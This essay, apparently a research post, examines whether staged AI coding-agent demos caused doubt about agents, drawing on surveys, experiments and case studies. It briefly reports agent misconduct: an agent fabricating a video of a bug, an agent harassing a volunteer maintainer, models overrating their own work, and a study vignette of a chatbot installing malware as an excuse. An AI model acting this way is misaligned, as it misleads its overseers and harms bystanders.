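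Luu wrote that a company would immediately fire a person who did this. He still found the experience so useful that he began using agents more and more. To deal with their unreliability, he relies heavily on automated testing, using a program that generates many varied inputs and looks for failures. He does not trust the agents to design these tests alone. As of June 2026, he found that they missed basic cases that a person's hastily written tests would cover. With his direction, however, they found real bugs within minutes on most projects. A system he built to turn customers' complaints into proposed fixes had produced no known false alarms.

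Some sceptics changed their minds only about programming or routine work. In *AI Skeptic PWNED by Facts and Logic*, an episode of the podcast muckrAIkers, one host explains what changed his mind and discusses rote tasks, but another part is called "AGI Is Still BS".

Surveys suggest the shift went well beyond a few well-known engineers. Cal Newport asked more than 300 software developers that winter how AI was changing their jobs, and most described moving from writing code to instructing agents. At least one was a reader who had written to Newport about how much he loved Claude Code, so the group may have been unusually enthusiastic.

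In August 2026 JetBrains (2026), which sells programming tools, reported that developers estimated that about 47 percent of their code was written entirely by agents, about 27 percent entirely by hand and about 38 percent with some help. These shares add up to 112 percent, so they are rough impressions, and the spread among developers is more informative. One developer in five wrote no code without AI, but only about 22 percent left more than 80 percent of their code to agents.

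Notion, Amplify and Vercel (2026) wrote that "Agents were a meme in 2025". They found in a survey that 65 percent of teams using agents let them change data only with human involvement, while 25 percent gave them full autonomy. Notion and Vercel sell AI products, but the finding that most teams wanted supervision does little to promote those products.

### Those who went back, and those who never switched

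Newport describes a senior engineer in Silicon Valley whose view of AI coding changed twice. In January 2026 the engineer, previously a sceptic, wrote that Claude Code had changed his job overnight and cut a week's task to about two days. Months later he wrote that features he had generated with it had twice crashed his company's product, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened a third time. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport reports him saying that the code looked reasonable but hid bugs that were hard to spot. He had gone back to writing most of his code by hand, and used AI for tests, throw-away scripts and other narrow jobs.

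Several readers who replied to Newport had similar stories. One had enjoyed using Claude Code on a new personal project, but he had to redo most of the tasks he gave it on his employer's complicated reinsurance software. His largest change worked for one case and broke all the others. Another reader fixed a nasty bug with Claude, spent days checking the code and got it through a strict review, but then could barely explain the fix to his manager. The readers who were still happy with agents were mostly building new programs. This pattern is plausible, because a new program has no earlier decisions for an agent to misunderstand.

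Newport concluded that leaving AI to write all code "isn't currently sustainable", though he expects programmers to keep using it. He also argued that almost every AI breakthrough since the previous summer had been in code or mathematics. The rise on the Remote Labor Index, which includes architecture and video projects, is evidence against this. On Better Offline, the podcast of the AI critic Ed Zitron, Newport argued that programming is a poor guide to other work because Claude Code deals with text and files, which suit a language model, while most of what people do on computers is harder. Zitron asked how many years have to pass without industries crumbling before people stop saying that it is imminent.

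Jeff Geerling, who makes videos about computers and open-source software, objected to the burden agents place on other people. *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (Geerling, 2026) describes how somebody's agent harassed the volunteer maintainer of a project for refusing to merge its code. Scientific American also reports that low-quality AI submissions take up maintainers' time on some projects. An agent can take more time from strangers than it saves its owner, and the owner's enthusiasm will not reflect that loss.

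Carl Brown, who exposed the Devin video, has given no clear sign of changing his mind. In April 2025 he told his newsletter readers that he still thought AI was good at repeating what it had memorised and bad at judgement (Brown, 2025). On 27 February 2026 freeCodeCamp released an interview with him about the hype and the usefulness of coding agents (freeCodeCamp, 2026). *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing* (freeCodeCamp, 2026) lists the links he discussed. They include a report that Claude 4.6 is good at finding security bugs, but also an older paper on earlier language models doing similar work, and posts in which Karpathy first promoted Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and then called it "a dumpster fire". Brown had less to take back than some of the people who cited him, because his main complaint in 2024 was about Cognition's honesty.

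Converts had doubts too. By May 2026 Simon Willison no longer read every line that agents wrote, even in software that other people relied on. He felt guilty about this and worried that each success made him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment, according to Schwartz's *Notes from the AI Coding Transition* (2026). Ronacher wrote in June that the models add fallbacks where they should make errors impossible, so a program looks sturdier as it gets harder to understand. Mario Zechner, whose software helped start the boom in agents, told The Wall Street Journal that agents are of limited use once a system is large and complex enough (*Vibe-Coded AI 'Slop' Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code*, 2026).

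### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 the code editor company Cursor announced that a large group of agents had built a web browser from scratch. The agents had worked for nearly a week and written more than a million lines of code, according to the company's post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser only "kind of" worked and was far behind Chrome, but simple websites loaded quickly and looked largely right. Cursor put the browser's code on GitHub.

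Within days a blogger called embedding-shapes had tried to build Cursor's browser and failed. The published code did not compile, and neither did the earlier versions that the blogger tried. In the post *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), the blogger also pointed out that Cursor had given no instructions for reproducing its screenshots. Other critics objected to the description "from scratch", because the browser used existing libraries from Servo, an open-source browser engine, to parse web pages and their styles.

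Cursor then repaired the build and added instructions. Willison followed them, got the browser running and opened real websites in it. The pages had obvious glitches but were readable and mostly correct. The agents had produced a crude browser, but Cursor had announced it before outsiders could run it. "From scratch" was an exaggeration, though a browser needs much more than parsing.

### Anthropic's C compiler

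Three weeks later Anthropic published a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher there, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write it in parallel. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) reports that they wrote about 100,000 lines for just under $20,000, and that the compiler could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor.

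Carlini disclosed more than Cursor had. The compiler used GCC, the standard open-source compiler, for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program, were still faulty. The programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and late in the project new features often broke old ones.

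Users soon found a fault that was not on the list. On some computers the compiler could not build "Hello, world", the first program in most textbooks, because it looked for standard files in the wrong place. Giving it the right location solved the problem, so the fault was in the setup and did not refute the claim about Linux. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, read the code and judged it a competent textbook design with nothing new. Critics also disputed Carlini's phrase "clean-room implementation". The agents had no internet access, but the model had very probably seen the source code of existing compilers in training.

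Publishing the code made these arguments shorter and more precise than the one about Devin. In 2024 Brown took about a month to publish his analysis, and he had to work from video frames because he could not run Devin. In 2026 critics could build the program themselves, and a company could answer them by fixing it. The dispute was now about how good the result was and how much it relied on earlier software, rather than whether the agent had done the job. Published code still doesn't show how many projects failed before the one on display, and it is a poor record of how much people steered the agents.

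Carlini's agents also had unusually good conditions for building the compiler. They could compare their output with GCC's and had large collections of existing tests. Conditions were similarly good in a later project, in which AI rewrote Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in another programming language. Some people dismissed that result because the agents could check everything against the old version. Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), replied that the AI had written a million lines and refined them over a couple of months into reliable software now running on millions of developers' machines. The result is real, but most software has no finished original to compare it with.

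### Devin after the Upwork video

*Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025), published by Cognition, reported that customers had merged 67 percent of Devin's proposed changes, up from 34 percent a year before. The company recommended giving Devin jobs with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It admitted that Devin did badly with vague requests and with changes of plan partway through a job. Answer.AI had complained of similar problems.

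The merge rate is encouraging, but it depends on more than Devin's ability. Customers who have learned which tasks Devin does badly will stop assigning them, which raises the rate even if Devin stays the same. An outside study of public GitHub projects, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), found that maintainers accepted changes from Devin and four other agents less often than changes from people.

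Checking the work remains a large part of using Devin. In an interview with Latent Space, Cognition discussed using screenshots and video to make customers confident enough to merge a change. Luu's fabricated bug video is a reason to record the real program with something other than the agent's own script.

In September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition used Devin to factor an 862-bit RSA number, meaning that he found the two primes whose product it is. Numbers of this kind protect encrypted messages, and the public record for factoring these challenge numbers had been 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) explains that the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Stephen Weis of Anthropic beat Lu's record with Claude 16 days later. Both men worked for companies that sell agents,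 and the hardware and older software deserve much of the credit. But anyone can check the answers without a video by multiplying the primes, so, unlike with the Upwork job, it is certain that the men obtained the results they claimed.

### Code output grew faster than releases

The newsletter Understanding AI interviewed more than a dozen programmers and managers in 2026 and concluded that AI was making programmers more productive, though not as quickly as a popular essay had claimed. The size of the gain depends heavily on what one measures.

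*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. The revert rate is good evidence against the fear that agents would fill the code with obvious mistakes. The number of changes is weaker evidence that output doubled, because developers told to double their output can also split their work into smaller changes.

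Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the full 180 percent, each release would have involved about twice as much coding activity as before. Some of that may have gone into better software, but the downloads give little sign that users noticed. Dubach describes a similar tension in the findings of DORA, a research programme on software delivery, which linked AI adoption to both more delivered work and more instability.

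Besides writing the code for a release, someone has to decide what to build, review it and deal with what goes wrong. Willison said on *Lenny's Podcast* in November 2026 that typing out the code was the one engineering skill that was fading, and that his other skills were the reason he could use agents so fast (Willison, 2026).

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the standard, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are nearly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important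 findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so asking a model to check the result would not have caught the problem.

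## Did the misleading demos cause the doubt?

Most of the programmers who changed their minds about agents in late 2025 and 2026 said that using newer products had persuaded them. This does not explain their earlier doubt, which the Gemini and Devin videos may have caused. The strongest version of this claim is that people who learned the videos were misleading concluded that companies fake their agents, stopped believing good news about agents from anyone, and so missed much of the improvement in 2025.

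If the misleading demos caused the doubt, the doubters must have known about the demos, and the demos should appear among their reasons. They should also have doubted agents more than similar people who had never heard of the demos. And they must have ignored other evidence, such as independent tests, that would have corrected them. Experiments show that deception can spread distrust well beyond the deceiver, but there is much less evidence for the rest of the claim.

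### How distrust spreads from one seller to another

*The Defensive Consumer* (Darke and Ritchie, 2007) reports a series of studies in which people who had been deceived by one advertisement became more negative about later ones, including those from other companies. The effect carried over to other regions, kinds of products and types of claims, and it hurt even companies whose products were better. Darke and Ritchie explain that deception activates a negative stereotype of advertising in general, which people then use to defend themselves. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007) reports that the effect persisted for advertisements people saw 24 hours later.

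So Cognition's video could have damaged the credibility of a rival that had done nothing wrong. But 24 hours is much shorter than the year or more between the two videos and most of the doubt in 2025. Also, Darke and Ritchie measured attitudes to advertising, and a person who distrusts every advertisement for agents can still believe an independent test.

People also generalise from one AI system to another. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) reported 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read that Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a 1-to-7 scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a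 difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The difference was about the same (0.34) among people with a background in computing or technology.

Longoni and colleagues found that people think of algorithms as more alike than human workers. When participants were told that the algorithms had little in common, they no longer generalised more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. But agents often have a lot in common, because many products run on the same few language models. Princeton's SWE-agent used an OpenAI model and scored about as well as Devin. So it was reasonable in 2024 to expect other agents to fail roughly as often as Devin did, but Devin's failure rate didn't show how often agents built on the models of late 2025 would fail.

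In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in four more experiments. They attribute it to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors. Someone with that belief might well expect next year's agents to repeat this year's mistakes. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a related "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one system makes people less willing to use unrelated ones.

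These experiments concern AI that makes mistakes, whereas Google and Cognition misled people about AI. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) comes a little closer, because it involves deliberate wrongdoing. In its first experiment, with 727 participants, some people read about a chatbot assistant that installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. On a seven-point scale of how prone chatbots in general are to immoral acts, they gave an average rating of 3.93, compared with 2.74 among people who read about a well-behaved chatbot. But they were rating chatbots' morals rather than their abilities, and the wrongdoer was a chatbot rather than a company.

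### Experiments on exaggerated AI claims

In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) tested how people react to a company's false claims about whether it uses AI. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious firm and later getting less cover than they had expected. The firm had claimed either to use AI or not to use it, and the participants then learned whether the claim was true.

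| What the firm claimed | What it did | Average attitude to the firm, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| It used AI | Used AI | 2.49 |
| It used AI | Used no AI | 2.44 |
| It used no AI | Used AI | 2.12 |
| It used no AI | Used no AI | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare the first two rows and conclude that a false boast had no effect. Hiding AI did a lot of damage, with a difference of 0.97 standard deviations between the last two rows. Boasting looks worse when the second row is compared with the fourth. The firm used no AI in either case, but participants liked it almost a full point less when it had falsely claimed to. Part of that gap may come from a dislike of insurers that advertise AI, whether or not they are lying. Participants judged only the firm that had lied, so the experiment can't show whether distrust spreads to its competitors.

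An exaggerated claim can also raise expectations for as long as people believe it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 people moved a pointer to targets with a computer mouse. They expected to do significantly better when they thought AI was helping them, but there was no AI and they did no better. Similarly, Answer.AI's testers expected new projects to be Devin's strength partly because of the Upwork video, so the misleading demo caused them to overrate an agent.

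*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) still lists the effect of such claims on consumer trust as a question for researchers. A fairly simple experiment could test this directly: show half the participants Carl Brown's criticism of the Devin video, ask all of them to predict how well another company's agent will perform, and then see who changes their prediction after reading independent results.

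### False alarms

Research on weather warnings has tested whether people still respond to good information from a source that has often been wrong. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024), people in the UK received 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons. They saw a forecast with the probability of extreme conditions and decided how many points to spend on protection. For the first nine seasons, one group had an accurate forecast, which gave a false alarm about 14 percent of the time, while another group's forecast gave one about 47 percent of the time.

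People who had seen more false alarms were willing to pay less after a warning, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. But this effect was small compared with the effect of the stated probability. Even people who had seen many false alarms paid more when the forecast risk was higher.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. The experiment had 354 participants and found a moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference, but people followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. Results outside the laboratory are mixed.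 Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite several studies in which false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings, and others on hurricanes and tornadoes that found no clear effect.

If people treat AI companies like weather forecasters, a series of bad demos should make them more cautious but not lead them to ignore benchmark scores. The comparison is imperfect because the participants in these experiments soon found out whether each forecast was right. Someone who reads about agents but never uses them gets no such feedback.

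Criticism of a demo may also spread more distrust than the demo itself. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* found that false results on a search page did not make people trust the accurate ones less, but a banner warning about the reputation of sources did, lowering the average trust rating for accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47. The effect is small, but Brown's video could have had a similar one on viewers who had never seen Cognition's demo.

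### How much should a staged demo change a belief?

Some loss of confidence after a staged demo is correct, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that agents can do a certain job. In odds, that is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the ability is real than if it is not:

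new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The reader then sees a demo that seems three times as likely if the ability is real as if it is not. The odds rise to 0.75, which is a chance of 0.75/1.75, or 43 percent. Later the reader learns that companies stage such demos whether or not the ability is real. The demo's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, not 3, and the chance returns to 20 percent. This drop only reverses an increase that the demo did not justify.

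The chance that the ability is real should fall below 20 percent only if companies are more likely to stage a demo when they lack the ability. If they are twice as likely to, the odds halve from 0.25 to 0.125 and the chance falls to 11 percent. If an independent test then gives a result that is four times likelier when the ability is real, the odds rise to 0.5 and the chance to 33 percent.

| What the reader knows | Odds | Chance that the ability is real |
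|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| A demo, taken at face value | 0.75 | 43% |
| Companies stage demos either way | 0.25 | 20% |
| Staging is twice as likely without the ability | 0.125 | 11% |
| A good independent test, starting from 11% | 0.5 | 33% |
| A good independent test, starting from 20% | 1 | 50% |

Lowering the estimate from 20 to 11 percent is reasonable for the product in the video, because a company whose agent works has less need to fake a demo. It is an overreaction if the reader has no such reason, or if they lower their estimate for every other company's agent too. Staying at 11 percent after the good test is a worse mistake, because the test does not depend on the company's honesty.

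An overreaction to the demo also matters less as tests accumulate. After three good tests of this kind, a reader who started at 11 percent should be at 89 percent, and one who started at 20 percent should be at 94 percent. An early bad impression of Devin therefore can't explain much underrating at the end of 2025 unless the reader also ignored or distrusted the tests. Real benchmark results overlap, however, and some answers had leaked, so five scores on SWE-bench Verified are not five independent tests.

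A reader who discounts the next company's demo can still treat it as some evidence. For example, a reader might once have thought that a convincing demo would appear 90 percent of the time if the ability were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not. After the scandals, the reader raises the second figure to 60 percent. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, so a new demo raises a 20 percent belief that the ability is real to 27 percent instead of 43.

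### How programmers reacted in April 2024

Brown's analysis of the Upwork video led to a long online discussion among programmers. One commenter came close to the strongest version of the claim, writing that agents "suck and have sucked since the first faked demo 2 years ago". But that would put the first faked demo in 2022, before either video. The same commenter was happy to leave real progress to the big laboratories, including Google's DeepMind.

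Another commenter did connect Devin with Gemini and was unsure whether to trust "a single Google demo for a while". This person thought OpenAI had done better by presenting in real time, and wanted Google to win back trust by releasing uncut demos for some time. This was ordinary skepticism about one company's videos, and the commenter believed it could be overcome.

Several people wanted better evidence. One had tried other hyped agents and found that they took more time and money than an ordinary coding assistant. This commenter gave much more weight to benchmarks such as SWE-bench, but had studied its tasks and found them small. The commenter still expected agents to improve dramatically within a few years. Another linked to SWE-agent and argued that open-source code matters because "you cant fake it there". Someone else asked how to get access to Devin to test its claims.

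Some of the doubt was older than the Devin video. One commenter quoted the programmer Steve Yegge, who had said on a podcast in late 2023, "I'll believe in agents when somebody shows me one that works." Another commenter had ignored Devin from the start because its slogans sounded too good to be true.

Some doubters in the discussion cited the videos, though mainly as a reason to distrust the companies. These people had chosen to join this one discussion, many of them anonymously, and their views of agents a year later are unknown.

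### The reasons sceptics gave in 2025

If the videos had a lasting effect, the case against agents in 2025 should mention them, but the best-known sceptics mainly made other arguments. Willison doubted agents because he had seen few that worked and thought language models were too gullible. He had used ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, an early tool that wrote and ran its own code, since 2023, so his doubt did not come from inexperience. Gary Marcus relied on a benchmark of office work, a test of bookkeeping and a security study. Cal Newport compared executives' promises with the products that followed. Andrej Karpathy's distrust of demos came from self-driving cars.

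Tangermann's January 2025 article is different because it quotes Cognition's claim that Devin could make money. But it uses the video only for contrast and bases its argument on Answer.AI's trial.

So none of these five prominent writers relied mainly on the videos to make their argument. The five are not a representative sample, and a writer can be influenced by something without mentioning it. By 2025, writers may have used the word "hype" to refer to a series of disappointments that included both videos. But people who doubted agents because of the videos would have had little reason to hide it, since a faked demo is a persuasive example.

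The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was too high for coding agents and too low for computer-use agents. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a backlash against Devin's video had caused the doubt, since Devin was a coding agent and the backlash should have lowered expectations of coding agents most. But most respondents were interested in AI and expected fast progress, so a backlash among other people would not show up in their answers.

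### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

In 2025 many people believed a false story that an AI product had been faked. Builder.ai, a start-up that made apps for customers, went bankrupt that year. Mashable, India's Business Standard and other outlets reported that its AI, Natasha, had really been engineers in India, 700 of them in most versions.

Gergely Orosz repeated the story in his newsletter, then corrected it a week later after talking to former Builder.ai engineers. In *The Pulse #137*, Orosz (2025) reports that a team of about 15 engineers had built a working code generator on top of the language models GPT and Claude. The tool planned the work, wrote tests, generated code and proposed a change only if the tests passed.

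Builder.ai did employ many programmers, but it did not hide them. It also sold custom software development, and used between 500 and 1,000 outside developers in several countries to build customers' apps. Orosz thinks the number 700 came from this. As early as 2021, the company's advertising had Natasha promise that "me and my network of geeks" would build the customer's app.

The story was also technically implausible. People take much longer than language models to write software, so customers would have noticed the delay. By 2024, any programmer who had to answer within minutes would have used a language model, and the company could have saved 700 salaries by connecting the model directly.

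The Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting. A finance writer then shared it with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn, and many publications quoted the original post. Orosz's account relies on former employees, who feared for their careers and so had a reason to defend their work. But they described the system in detail, and he had no obvious motive to correct a story he had published himself.

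People believed it partly because Builder.ai was already in disgrace. Its estimate of 2024 revenue had fallen from $220 million to about $55 million, and it faced allegations of accounting fraud. A reader who believed the accounts were false could easily believe the product was fake too. Builder.ai had also made an edited demo. A cut in its promotional videos from April 2024 hid several minutes of waiting while the code generator ran.

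The episode is good evidence that, by mid-2025, people in the technology business could accept a claim of fakery with very little checking. In terms of the worked example, they overestimated how often companies stage their products. The episode is weak evidence that Google or Cognition had taught them to overestimate it. In the April 2024 discussion, one commenter already described a company that used low-paid workers to make its supposedly AI-made 3D models, and expected more start-ups to do the same. Stories about people hidden inside machines are much older. Orosz mentions the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine from 1770 that concealed a human player.

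### Other reasons for doubt

Bad experiences with real products are a simpler explanation for much of the doubt. *Great expectations and broken promises* (Darke, Ashworth and Main, 2010) found that people disappointed by one product can come to distrust unrelated products and companies too. A programmer who wasted a day on Devin could therefore have become suspicious of all agents without ever seeing the Upwork video. A misleading demo can also add to the disappointment by raising expectations that the product then fails to meet.

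The kind of failure also matters. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports laboratory experiments on how people judge AI from its successes and failures. The main hypothesis is that people take failure at a task humans find easy as strong evidence that the AI is bad overall. Agents often fail at such tasks, as ChatGPT Agent did with Newport's drop-down menu. The same mistake by a human worker would suggest a general lack of ability, but an agent that can't use a menu may still be able to fix a difficult bug. A person who judges the agent by human standards will therefore underrate it at programming.

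This explanation accounts for the drop in approval of AI tools in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey better than the demos do. The drop came more than a year after the Gemini video, and the programmers' main complaint was that answers were almost right, a problem people discover by using the tools.

Executives' promises were also more recent than the videos and covered many more products. Sam Altman's talk of agents joining the workforce gave critics a standard that most agents failed to meet. Someone who expected a digital employee and got a tool that fixes bugs might call agents a disappointment, even if the tool was a real improvement and they had a fairly accurate idea of what it could do.

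Doubters could also have good reason to discount independent tests, since METR's studies showed that a high score did not guarantee acceptable code or faster work. In the worked example, a test that matches daily work poorly might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, which would raise a 20 percent belief to only 27 percent. Someone who barely reacted to a new SWE-bench record may have been thinking of their own code rather than Devin's video.

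Worry about jobs is harder to assess. It could make programmers want agents to fail and pay more attention when they do. But people who fear that an agent will replace them must think it works, or at least that their employer will think so, which could lead them to overrate agents. Brown exposed Cognition's exaggeration partly because the public believed that AI might soon replace programmers.
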